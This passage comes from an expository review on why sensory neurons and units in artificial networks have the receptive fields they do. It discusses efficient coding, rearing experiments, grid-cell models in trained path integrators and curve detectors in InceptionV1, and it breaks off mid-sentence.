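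The other two accounts explain mostly different things, so neither replaces the other. Efficient coding doesn't predict how a receptive field will change when a drug blocks inhibition, because the drug changes the circuit but not the scene or the task. A circuit diagram doesn't explain why a cell that receives light from dark ground would need a different receptive field from one that receives light from bright sky.

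An answer also has to be true. Efficient coding gave correct answers about dim light and the differences across the mouse retina, but was less successful with changes in correlation. Circuit accounts can fail too, as the one drawn from Tanaka and colleagues' network seems to have done for the omitted flash.

Chirimuuta (2014) argues that efficient coding passes Woodward's test and is therefore a causal explanation by his standard. She cites a study by Wainwright, Schwartz and Simoncelli, which found that the best settings for normalization depend on image statistics and that cells can adjust to recent input. Barberis (2017), in *Mechanism, Explanatory Pluralism and Efficient Coding Explanation in Neuroscience*, replies that an explanation can pass the test without being causal.

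Barberis uses the puzzle of whether anyone could walk across each of Königsberg's seven bridges exactly once. Such a walk is possible only if no more than two of the city's land areas have an odd number of bridges, and all four did. This mathematical fact explains why everyone who tried had failed, and it shows that one more bridge would have made the walk possible. Barberis thinks the trade-offs in efficient coding explain in the same way, because a trade-off is not an event or a causal property of the cell. Chirimuuta later came to agree that efficient coding is not causal, arguing that its answers do not describe interventions on the cell.

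This conclusion seems too broad. A city can build a bridge, and an experimenter can dim a light or change the images an animal sees. When the surround weakens in dim light, the light level is one of the causes. But nobody can intervene on the uncertainty principle or on the rule that averaging reduces independent noise. An explanation of why a weak surround suits dim light combines causal facts about light and noise with mathematical facts about filters.

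Brun and colleagues also reach a mixed verdict. They compare several accounts of computational explanation, including Chirimuuta's, and conclude that many can meet the same criteria as causal explanations but some cannot.

In a companion paper, Cao and Yamins combine the two kinds of explanation. They argue that we understand a system when we know what its behavior depends on, and that in living things this includes higher-level constraints, such as what the animal must be able to do. If a task is difficult, few mechanisms can perform it, so knowing the task helps explain why the brain has the mechanism it does.

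How much a task explains depends on how many possibilities it rules out. By this measure, whitening is a weak constraint and sparse coding is a much stronger one.

Efficient coding also answers a slightly different question from Woodward's, because it gives the receptive field that would have been best under other conditions rather than what would have happened. If the scenes around an animal changed, the best field would change at once, but the animal's cells might keep their old fields. The two answers agree only if some process moves the cells toward the best solution.

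## How a cell or unit comes to have a useful field

A cell may have a field that solves some problem perfectly and still have it for another reason. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this objection to explanations by natural selection in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), accusing many evolutionary biologists of confusing a trait's present use with the reason it originated. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces between the rounded arches that support a dome. Any dome on rounded arches has them, but in St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had planned the building around them.

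Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists treated trade-offs as the only limit on perfection, so that even a flawed trait counted as optimal. The same complaint can be made about efficient coding. A theorist can always adjust the noise, the costs or the penalty, as Rehn and Sommer did with sparse coding, and so will rarely have to conclude that a field is not optimal.

A receptive field's usefulness can explain why a neuron has it only if some process links the benefit to the wiring. Natural selection does this if animals with slightly different fields leave different numbers of offspring. Learning does it if activity changes synapses in ways that improve the code. In either case, a different environment or task should eventually have led to a different field. If the field would have been the same whether or not it helped, its usefulness does not explain it.

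### Before the eyes open

Orientation tuning cannot start with learning from natural scenes. In 1963, Hubel and Wiesel found tuned cells in kittens with no visual experience. Some light passes through closed eyelids, but according to *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence* (2018), cells are also tuned in ferrets raised in darkness from before the age at which such light has any effect. Vision strengthens the tuning, and *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain* (2010) notes that the cortex's orderly map of orientations degrades if a kitten goes too long without vision. Direction selectivity in the ferret's cortex, by contrast, is absent at eye opening and requires vision to develop.

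The early tuning could come from inherited wiring, or from learning that begins before the eyes open. In the developing retina, bursts of firing spread from cell to cell in waves. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, proposed that the cortex learns from this activity in the same way it later learns from scenes. To test whether the waves have suitable statistics, they computed the independent components of small patches of simulated waves from a published model. The resulting filters were small and striped, like those computed from photographs.

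They then tried a more abstract kind of wave, to show that the result did not depend on one model of the retina:

1. On a square grid, mark a random fraction p of the points as able to become active.
2. Choose a place at random and activate all the marked points within a distance r.
3. Activate any other marked point that has at least t active points within that distance, and repeat until no more points qualify.
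4. Start further waves until more than 20 percent of the marked points are active.

With r = 3 and t = 5, waves die out when p is below about 0.48 and spread over the whole grid when p is higher. Near this threshold, the patterns look similar at every scale, as natural scenes roughly do. Their independent components were again striped. Random patterns with a 1/f spectrum did not produce striped filters, but the waves did, even after whitening. The filters therefore depend on the wavefront, a sharp boundary between active and quiet cells that resembles the edge of an object.

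Albert and colleagues present this as an existence proof. They acknowledge that in ferrets, retinal waves hardly overlap in time with the first activity of the visual cortex. Waves that arise in the thalamus or cortex may matter more, and physiologists know less about them. *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* (2014) applies a different learning objective to retinal waves. It looks for outputs that change slowly and obtains properties of complex cells.

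Even if the cortex does learn from waves, the same objection applies to the waves. The cells would be adapted to waves, and would suit natural scenes only because both contain edges. Selection may have shaped the waves to resemble scenes in this way. But active patches have edges whenever active cells excite their neighbors, so the resemblance could be a by-product.

In mice, orientation tuning does not seem to depend on waves. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* (2016) reports that Hagihara and colleagues blocked spontaneous activity during development without reducing orientation selectivity. Activity may matter more for the balance among orientations. One orientation is overrepresented in the cortex at eye opening, and *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* (2024) notes that the even distribution found in adults does not form properly if both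 spontaneous and visual activity are absent.

### Wiring by chance

In 2004, Ringach suggested an origin for orientation tuning that requires no learning. *On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex* (Ringach, 2007) sets out a simplified version for the cat. Ganglion cells of the same type are spaced fairly regularly. On-center and off-center cells are positioned independently of each other, except that two cells cannot occupy the same spot. An on-center cell's nearest neighbor therefore tends to be an off-center cell. Each cell in the thalamus relays the signal of one ganglion cell, and each cortical cell adds up the inputs around one point. The weights of these inputs fall with distance from that point, equally in all directions and so quickly that only a few inputs matter.

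Suppose a cortical cell's two main inputs are an on-center cell and an off-center cell just to its right. A vertical bar of light over the on-center cell supplies 1 unit of excitation. A horizontal bar covers both cells, so it adds 1 unit and removes 1, and the cortical cell does not respond. The cell is tuned to vertical bars, although the wiring rule does not specify orientation and nothing in the model selects for a good code.

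The model explains why many simple cells have one excitatory and one inhibitory region side by side. It also produces realistic maps of preferred orientation across the cortex, including pinwheels, the points around which all orientations meet. However, its fields are less elongated than real ones. In Schiller's monkeys, cells also stayed tuned to orientation without the on-center pathway. A cell with input from only one on-center and one off-center neighbor would have been left with one round region and no preferred orientation, so adult fields must have more structure than a chance pairing provides. The model also assumes that the on- and off-center mosaics are independent, but Roy and colleagues found that on- and off-center fields lie further apart than chance would place them, though opposite neighbors could still end up side by side.

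If the model is right about how the fields begin, their orientation tuning is a by-product of the even spacing of ganglion cells. Selection may favor that spacing because it covers the scene without gaps, and cortical cells that each sample a few neighboring ganglion cells would then have oriented fields whether or not those fields were useful. Selection or learning could still preserve and improve them afterward. Albert and colleagues suggest that simple growth rules produce rough fields and activity then refines them.

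### Striped rooms and rerouted eyes

Rearing experiments test whether animals that see different things develop different receptive fields. In 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper kept kittens in the dark except for several hours a day in a cylinder with stripes of a single orientation. They later found no cells that preferred the perpendicular orientation. But as Hunt and colleagues recount, another early study found no effect on the distribution of preferred orientations, and a third found a moderate effect. The laboratories used different equipment and animals of different ages, and some may have recorded from an unrepresentative sample of cells.

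Optical imaging, which maps large areas of cortex at once, later confirmed the effect but not its size. Frank Sengpiel and colleagues found that the experienced orientation took up about 60 percent more cortex than usual. Shigeru Tanaka and colleagues found an increase of three to six times in kittens that wore goggles with cylindrical lenses.

The type of stimulus may explain some of the disagreement. *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex* (2009) describes four kittens whose goggles showed them stationary stripes of one orientation. After two or three weeks, three had more cortex than usual devoted to that orientation, and the fourth had less. In those three, the excess later vanished or became a deficit. Goggles that instead let kittens see a moving world blurred along one axis had a lasting effect.

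When an animal is raised seeing only one orientation, the proportion of cells that prefer it can rise because cells change their preference or because cells tuned to unseen orientations stop responding. In mice, *Sensitivity Profile for Orientation Selectivity in the Visual Cortex of Goggle-Reared Mice* (2012) reports that more cells preferred the experienced orientation while the total number of orientation-tuned cells stayed the same. This suggests that cells switched preference, though previously untuned cells could have replaced lost ones.

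*An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset* (2020) gives clearer evidence that input can dictate a field. Young ferrets spent several hours watching gratings whose stripes jumped between positions in an irregular order instead of drifting steadily. Cortical cells became selective for this unnatural motion in ferrets with no previous visual experience, but developed ordinary direction selectivity in ferrets with 1 to 10 days of experience. Around the time of eye opening, vision thus seems to stop determining what the cells prefer and start helping them complete a pattern that is already set.

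Surgeons have also changed which part of the cortex receives visual input. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the method, which Douglas Frost developed in hamsters and Mriganka Sur in ferrets. In a newborn animal, the surgeon destroys part of the midbrain where many fibers from the eye normally end, and cuts the fibers that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus. Fibers from the eye then grow into the auditory thalamus, which relays their signals to the auditory cortex.

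In 1988, Sur and colleagues reported that cells in the auditory cortex of these ferrets responded to light, and that some responded best to a particular orientation or direction of movement. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur found that the area also had a map of preferred orientations with pinwheels, though the map was less orderly than the one in the visual cortex. Since these cells had the position and ancestry of auditory neurons, their visual fields must have depended on the input from the eye.

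The auditory cortex may have learned oriented fields from visual activity, or it may perform an operation common to all sensory cortex, which yields such fields whenever the input comes from a retina. Chance wiring would be one such operation, since it needs only mosaics of on- and off-center cells and a cortex that adds up neighboring inputs. *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) favors pre-existing capacities and notes that Sur and colleagues had themselves suggested a form of processing shared between the senses. It also describes cats deaf from birth. Cooling their primary auditory cortex did not impair their vision, so losing one sense does not by itself make that area serve another. But these cats had not undergone the surgery, so their eyes had no new route to the auditory cortex.

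### Local fields that emerge in training

In an artificial network, the process that forms the fields is fully known. Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the network's error. Training is thus designed to produce fields that reduce error on the training task, but that task need not involve efficient coding.

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, asked when this process makes a unit respond to only a small part of an image. They used fully connected networks, in which every unit starts with random weights on all the pixels. The task was to tell apart two kinds of synthetic image, one with finer patches than the other. To make an image, they drew smooth random values z_i from a bell-shaped distribution and transformed each one:

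x_i = ψ(g z_i)/Z(g)

Here ψ is an S-shaped curve and Z(g) keeps the pixel variance constant. With a small gain g, the image stays blurry. With a large gain, most pixels end up near one of two extreme values, and the patches have sharp edges.

They measured how local each unit's field was with the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = Σ w_i⁴ / (Σ w_i²)²

The inverse participation ratio measures how localized a unit's weights are. It equals 1 if a unit has a single nonzero weight, and 1/784 if all 784 weights of a 28-by-28-pixel image are equal. Ingrosso and Goldt trained a network with 100 hidden units, and about half developed local fields, while the others developed wave-like patterns across the whole image. They then trained the network on blurry images with exactly the same correlations between pixels. No local fields appeared, although the network was only slightly less accurate. As in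 sparse coding, correlations between pairs of pixels were not enough to produce local fields.

The fields formed in two stages. At first the network learned only from pairwise correlations, and its error on the sharp images matched the prediction of a theory that treats them as blurry ones. The theory began to fail just as the fields became local. For a simplified single unit, Ingrosso and Goldt separated the influence of pairwise correlations from the influence of statistics involving four pixels at a time. When they removed the four-pixel influence from the equation, the unit's field no longer became local.

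Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, worked out how this happens in a single unit early in training. Its weights w change according to

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ(Σ₁w/√⟨Σ₁w, w⟩) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

where τ sets the speed of learning, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ hold the correlations between pixels in the two kinds of image. The last term limits the overall size of the weights. The first determines their shape. For each pixel, the expression in brackets is the correlation a between that pixel and the unit's total input, and φ converts it into a push on the weight. If the pixels have a variance of 1, then approximately

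φ(a) ≈ √(2/π) (a − κa³/6)

where κ is the kurtosis of the brightness of a single pixel. The table compares the push at two pixels, one with twice the correlation of the other, leaving out the constant √(2/π):

| Distribution of pixel brightness | κ | Push at a = 0.3 | Push at a = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only two values, +1 and −1 | −2 | 0.309 | 0.672 | 2.17 |
| Bell-shaped | 0 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 2.00 |
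| Sharply peaked (Laplace) | 3 | 0.287 | 0.492 | 1.72 |

When κ is negative, weights that are already somewhat larger in one region of the image increase their lead over the rest until the field is confined to that region. When κ is positive, the weights in other regions catch up. In simulations from 30 random starting points, fields were consistently local for clearly negative κ and spread out for positive κ. In 26 of 28 runs, the equation also predicted the exact pixel where the trained unit's field peaked.

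Lufkin and colleagues also proved that a unit develops a wave-like field when trained on images from a broad class of distributions, those whose contours of equal probability are ellipses, however far the distribution is from bell-shaped. Their networks needed negative κ to develop local fields, but independent component analysis found local filters in images with a κ of 7.66. The two processes can therefore produce similar fields from some inputs and different fields from others.

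This could matter for the rearing experiment that Hunt and colleagues proposed, because the brightness of the points in their noise has a strongly positive κ. Their sparse coding model predicts tiny fields, but a cortex that learned like Lufkin and colleagues' unit should not develop local fields. The comparison is loose because that unit, unlike a kitten, learns from labeled examples.

Both studies show that local fields can arise without a penalty on activity or a reward for efficiency, but neither accounts for simple cells. Lufkin and colleagues' units had no preferred orientation, and both studies used artificial images. Ingrosso and Goldt note that fully connected networks trained to classify ordinary images do not develop local fields without special techniques.

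### Fields imposed by design

In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) instead gave artificial neurons their fields before training and measured whether the fields helped. In one task, the networks had to recognize spoken digits from 700 sound channels ordered by frequency. Each neuron received 74 neighboring channels in the aligned version and about as many randomly chosen channels in the control. A second task used recordings of hand gestures, and each aligned neuron received signals for one direction of motion.

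Alignment raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points for speech in a network of 110 neurons, and by 7.3 points for gestures in a network of 128. The gains were smaller, and not always statistically significant, at some other network sizes. Adorante and colleagues then shuffled the input channels in the same way for every recording, without changing the wiring rule. Each neuron still received the same number of channels, and neurons' inputs overlapped as much as before, but a neuron's channels no longer had neighboring frequencies, and the advantage disappeared. Alignment also had to suit the task. Fields for motion direction helped with gestures but not with recognizing objects in recordings where all the objects moved in the same way, while fields for position helped with the objects but not with gestures.

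The neurons in these networks can have more or fewer memory units, internal variables that retain past input for different lengths of time. Adorante and colleagues conclude that neurons with more memory benefit less from aligned fields. For gestures, the gain from alignment was 4.6 points with 3 memory units and more than 7 with intermediate numbers, and fell to 2.5 only with 21, the most they tested. For speech, the gain fell from about 1 point to nearly zero, but none of the differences in that series was significant. The conclusion is plausible, since a more capable neuron can do more with badly chosen inputs, but the evidence for a steady decline is weak.

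These experiments test whether a field is useful. They don't show how it arose, because the researchers chose the fields and held them fixed rather than letting selection or learning produce them. The experiments do compare a field directly with its alternatives in the same network, which many optimality explanations fail to do. If real neurons gain as much from aligned inputs, selection would have a benefit to act on, but showing that it did so would require evidence about the animal's history.

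Adorante and colleagues also let some fields emerge during training. They connected every neuron to all 700 sound channels and penalized large input weights. The neurons came to rely on limited bands of frequencies, which were broader and overlapped more than the imposed bands. These networks were 1.2 points less accurate than the aligned networks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

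## Grid cells and the use of trained networks as explanations

Some neuroscientists train a network on a task and compare its units with real neurons. If the units develop the same tuning when trained only on the task, the task may be the reason the neurons have it. Researchers have argued most about this inference for grid cells, which lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, a region that supplies input to the hippocampus. A grid cell's receptive field is in the animal's surroundings rather than on its retina. As the animal explores a room, the cell fires at places that form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers call the lattice hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbors.

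Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, list four facts for a theory to explain:

1. **Hexagonal tuning.** Each cell fires at the points of a hexagonal lattice.
2. **Shifted copies.** Grid cells form groups called modules. Cells in one module share a lattice, shifted by different amounts but not rotated, and together they cover the whole floor.
3. **Several modules.** A rodent has a handful of modules, each with a different lattice.
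4. **Heading cells.** Other cells fire at the points of a lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction.

The firing patterns of grid cells in a module are not exact shifted copies of one another. A 2025 study by Redman and colleagues found small but consistent differences in their spacing and orientation.

### A bump of activity that follows the animal

Most theories of grid cells involve path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's movements. The leading mechanistic account is the continuous attractor network, in which connections between cells hold activity in a localized bump and velocity signals move the bump.

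In a simple example, a mouse is on a straight track and has a module of six grid cells, A1 to A6, whose fields lie 10 cm apart. Each field repeats every 60 cm, so A1 fires at 0, 60 and 120 cm. The cells form a ring in which neighbors excite each other and more distant cells inhibit each other, which keeps a bump of activity in place while the mouse stands still. Each cell also excites two heading cells that share its field. The right-facing one sends its output to the next cell in the ring, and the left-facing one to the previous cell. When the mouse runs right, the right-facing cells are more active, and they move the bump from A1 to A2 and eventually from A6 back to A1.

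For position on a floor, the model replaces the ring with a sheet whose opposite edges join, so the possible positions of the bump form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, found this shape in the joint activity of recorded grid cells. Vollan and colleagues estimated from spike timing how grid cells and heading cells connect, and the pattern matched the model's shifted connections.

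Evidence from disrupting the cells is less direct. In 2018, Gil and colleagues removed one type of receptor from the entorhinal cortex and nearby areas in mice. This disrupted grid firing, though other spatially tuned cells kept their fields, and the mice became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington called such evidence "specific and strong," but reviewers objected that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents. Dorrell and Whittington agreed in their reply that they had overstated the case and that the disruptions were not perfectly precise.

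The attractor account explains how grid cells could track position, but not why their firing fields form a hexagonal pattern. *Continuous attractor network models of grid cell firing based on excitatory–inhibitory interactions* notes that such networks produce this pattern only if their connections are suitably arranged. In most models, theorists chose the connections to produce it.

### Networks trained to track position

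Training seemed to offer a way to explain grid cells without building the grid pattern into the model. In the usual setup, a network receives a simulated animal's starting position and its velocity at each moment, and gradient descent adjusts the weights until the output gives the animal's position. In 2018, Cueva and Wei reported that such a network developed square grids, and Banino and colleagues reported roughly hexagonal ones. Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, found it striking that a model with such a different starting point had arrived at the biological pattern, according to The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

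In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found that the units in Banino's network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise. Their own, simpler network developed regular hexagonal grids once they prevented its units from having negative activity. They presented this as a link between path integration and hexagonal grids.

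Their network had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells rather than report position as a pair of coordinates. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Each simulated place cell had a center-surround field.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested how much such choices matter by training more than 11,000 networks that varied in architecture, the units' response curves, training method and target (the output the network had to produce). A network counted as having learned the task if its average error was below 10 cm in an arena 2.2 meters wide, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal symmetry. Nearly 90 percent learned the task, but only about 10 percent of those (roughly 1,000 networks) produced grid-like units, according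 to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022).

The percentage depends on which settings the researchers tried, and they concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before. The comparison between targets is more informative, because networks learned to track position with all of them:

| What the network had to report | Grids |
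|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical coordinates | No |
| Distance and angle | No |
| Place cells with Gaussian fields | No more than in smoothed noise |
| Place cells with one center-surround field each, all the same size | Yes, with suitable settings |
| Place cells with several center-surround fields of different sizes | No |

Even the successful networks nearly always had a single module, and the width of the target fields determined its spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that a width of 12 cm worked well but 11 and 13 cm did not.

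### Why center-surround targets produce a lattice

Sorscher and colleagues' theory explains why the target matters so much. Let g(x) be one unit's activity when the animal is at place x. If the unit has a fixed amount of activity to distribute over the floor, it helps most to reproduce the targets when it maximizes

Σ_x,x′ g(x) C(x, x′) g(x′)

where C(x, x′) measures how similar the targets are at places x and x′. If this similarity depends only on the displacement between the two places, the best g is a wave, or a mixture of waves, at the spatial frequency where the target fields have the most power. For a center-surround field whose two parts have equal total weight, the power is

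P(k) = [exp(−σ_c²k²/2) − exp(−σ_s²k²/2)]²

where σ_c and σ_s are the widths of the center and the surround, and k is 2π times the number of cycles per unit of distance. A Gaussian field has only the first term. With σ_c = 1 and σ_s = 2, the formula gives:

| k | Power, Gaussian field | Power, center-surround field |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

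The Gaussian field has the most power at k = 0, which corresponds to uniform activity with no pattern. The center-surround field has the most power near k = 1, so it favors a wavelength about six and a half times σ_c. This is why the width of the target fields sets the grid spacing.

Waves in every direction are equally good, and how they combine depends on the requirement that activity not be negative. Two equal waves at right angles form a square grid with peaks of +2 and troughs of −2. Three equal waves 120 degrees apart form a hexagonal lattice with peaks of +3 and troughs of only −1.5. The hexagonal lattice therefore has less negative activity for the same strength of pattern.

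The center-surround field, which theorists of the retina wanted to explain, is here a doubtful assumption about place cells. Dorrell and Whittington note that Gaussian fields fit real place cells better, and many place cells have several fields. In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Using place cells as targets also leaves their fields unexplained. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) tries to avoid this with a model in which both kinds of field emerge.

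### The rebuttals

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied that hexagonal grids appear exactly when their theory predicts them. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered that the theory is about the training targets and has nothing to do with path integration. Sorscher's group had itself obtained grids from a network that received no velocity signal and so could not path-integrate.

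Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the theory's accuracy. Networks often failed to develop grids under conditions where the theory predicted them, and some developed square and hexagonal grids together. Sorscher's group had released code that produced square grids from Gaussian targets, but it relied on heavy dropout, the random silencing of units during training. When Schaeffer's group reduced the dropout, the grids disappeared and the network tracked position just as well.

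Schaeffer and colleagues are right that path integration did not produce the hexagons, since a network without it had them too. Their point about sensitive settings is weaker because, as Dorrell and Whittington observe, the brain might use the settings that work. One of their reviewers replied that theorists who adjust a model until grids appear cannot then cite the grids as evidence of what grid cells are for. New predictions would help settle this. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told the McGovern Institute that a network with many parameters can easily replicate a known result, whereas testing a prediction is informative whether or not the prediction holds.

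### What the shifted copies are for

The six cells on the track respond identically at 0 cm and 60 cm, because all their fields repeat at the same distance. If their spacings differed, some cells would respond differently at places where others respond the same. Shifted copies are therefore a poor way to represent position if that is the only goal. Models that optimize only the representation of position often produce place cells. Some produce hexagonal fields, but these fall into two groups rotated by 30 degrees from each other, a pattern not seen in recordings.

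The copies become useful when the animal moves. If A1 is active and the mouse takes a 10 cm step to the right, A2 should be active next, whichever of A1's fields the mouse was in. With irregular fields, the next cell would depend on the place, and the network would need to learn a separate rule for each combination of active cells. Dorrell and Whittington write the requirement as

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

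where g(x) is now the list of all the cells' activities at place x, and W(Δx) is a set of connection weights that depends on the step but not on the place.

A second module removes most of the ambiguity. Suppose it has five cells, B1 to B5, whose fields repeat every 50 cm. The two modules together repeat only every 300 cm, so 11 cells can distinguish 30 places, whereas 11 place cells with one field each distinguish 11. But the combined activity is harder to decode. A1 and B1 are both active at 0 cm, while A1 is active without B1 at 60 cm. A later cell that added their signals would respond half as strongly at 60 cm as at 0, so it needs a threshold, which is a form of nonlinear decoding, to respond only at 0.

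An objective based on weighted sums alone gains little from a second module. Dorrell and Whittington instead use a penalty that, for each pair of places, is proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the difference between the activity patterns at the two places and σ sets how large a difference is enough. Raising d from 0.5σ to 1.5σ reduces this expression from 0.88 to 0.32, but raising it from 3σ to 4σ saves only 0.01. The best code therefore concentrates on separating the places it confuses. With too few cells to give each place its own, and no negative activity, they found these optimal codes:

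| Objective | Position only | Position and path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

When cells were plentiful, place cells were best in every case. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that hexagonal tuning, shifted copies and several modules are explained by the combination of path integration, nonlinear decoding and biological constraints, mainly that firing is limited and nonnegative. These factors do not explain heading cells.

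Schaeffer and colleagues, who had been on the other side of the dispute, reached a similar position. In 2023, they trained a network to path integrate while keeping the activity patterns for different places well separated, and it developed several modules of grid cells without any place-cell targets. MIT's *New AI models emulate natural intelligence* points out that earlier networks had needed constant information about absolute position, which an animal does not have.

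### Removing one part at a time

These comparisons suggest a general test. A trained network explains a tuning only if someone can say which part of the objective, the data or the constraints produces it, and removing that part removes the tuning. Ingrosso and Goldt's networks pass, because their local fields disappeared when the images lost their sharp edges. For grid cells, the result depends on which fact is in question:

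| Part removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Center-surround shape of the targets | Hexagonal tuning disappears |
| Ban on negative activity | Fields become irregular |
| Path integration | Hexagons can remain, but the aligned copies disappear |
| Nonlinear objective | Only one module remains |

Path integration thus explains the shifted copies much better than it explains the hexagons, which the early papers credited to it. In Cao and Yamins's terms, path integration alone leaves too many mechanisms possible, since most of the 11,000 networks learned to track position without grids.

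The test's result holds only for the network tested, because different parts can have the same effect. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022) obtained hexagonal lattices by requiring that small steps of equal length change the network's activity by equal amounts. The lattices disappeared without that requirement. Dorrell and Whittington show that this kind of requirement also favors one band of spatial frequencies, much as center-surround targets do. Hexagonal tuning is therefore another case where different objectives can produce the same result, so finding it in a network does not show which objective the brain uses.

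Passing the test also shows only what produces the tuning in the network. The explanation applies to an animal only if whatever produces the tuning has a counterpart in the animal. Real neurons cannot fire at negative rates, and animals do need to track their movements, but nobody has found place cells with the required surrounds.

A close statistical fit to recordings cannot replace this evidence. In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues reported that trained networks predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks of the same kinds had few grid units. They suspect that the networks fit well because their activity varies in many independent ways, which gives a regression more patterns to combine. In a small comparison, networks with more varied activity predicted the mouse data better, but Schaeffer and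 colleagues cautioned that this was not yet strong evidence.

Researchers can also remove units from a trained network to see which ones path integration depends on. Studies by Schøyen et al. and Pettersen et al. found that standard networks could still path integrate without their grid units. Other units, whose fields are parallel bands across the floor, seem to do the path integration instead. According to an analysis by Chu et al., these band units split movement across the floor into two one-dimensional problems, and the grid units then combine their signals. In the attractor account, by contrast, grid cells track position themselves and heading cells move the bump, an arrangement that no trained network has yet reproduced.

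## Explaining single units and features in artificial networks

Researchers can read and change every weight in an artificial network, and those who train it also know the training data and the objective. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this to having unlimited access to a brain. They note that many authors, including Marr and later Jonas and Kording, have argued that even such access would leave much unexplained. What it leaves unexplained depends on which of three statements about a unit someone wants to establish:

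| Statement | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the unit responds to | It is active when the image contains a curve at a certain angle | Its activity for many different inputs |
| How the weights produce the response | It adds up the outputs of units that respond to pieces of the curve | The weights, and the effects of changing them |
| Why training produced the unit | Curves help the network to classify photographs | Networks trained with other data, objectives or designs |

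A trained network's weights contain everything needed to work out how it produces a response, but they do not show what different training would have produced. Surveys of the field use "why" differently than this report does. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses "explainability" for explaining why a system gave a certain output and "interpretability" for explaining how its internal parts work. An active wheel detector might explain an output in this sense, but it would not explain why the network has a wheel detector.

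### What a curve detector responds to

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying networks one unit and one connection at a time. Its main example was InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. Researchers already agreed that such networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that other units had meanings a person could state. Curve detectors are slightly more complex than edge detectors. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten of them in layer 3b, each responding most strongly to curves in a different orientation.

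In one test, a program adjusted the pixels of an image to raise a unit's activity as far as possible. The program always produced a curve, even when it also had to make the images varied. In another test, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit. As that unit's activity fell, the activity of the unit with the next preferred orientation rose. They also drew artificial curves, as physiologists do, and varied their radius, orientation and color. Some of these drawings raised a unit's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Drawn corners had a weaker effect, which grew as the corners became rounder. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations.

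These tests show that curves activate the units, but not that curves account for most of their activity. Nick Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated unit 379. The strongest responses were to clear curves. However, the unit was active in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly had no obvious curve.

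The researchers weighted each level of activity by how often it occurred. For example, if a unit has an activity of 10 in nine of a hundred cases and 200 in one, the single strong response supplies 200 of the total 290, or 69 percent. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of unit 379's activity. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labeling errors and noisy images. A closer look revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labeled as having none, but 45 percent is a large share to explain this way.

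Unit 379 also shows that the images that activate a unit most can suggest the wrong label. Many of these images are photographs of clocks, so someone who looked only at those might call it a clock detector. But a clock has a round rim, hands and numerals, and the unit's activity is a single number, which is not enough to tell which part of the image mattered. The researchers calculated how much each unit in the previous layer had contributed to the response, and found that it came from the curves. Drawings without clocks also activated the unit.

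The opposite mistake is also possible. In tests with drawn curves, unit 406 in the next layer, 4a, seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded, for no clear reason, at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Other units have no single correct label. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

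### Reading the circuit and rebuilding it

A curve detector's activity before its threshold is

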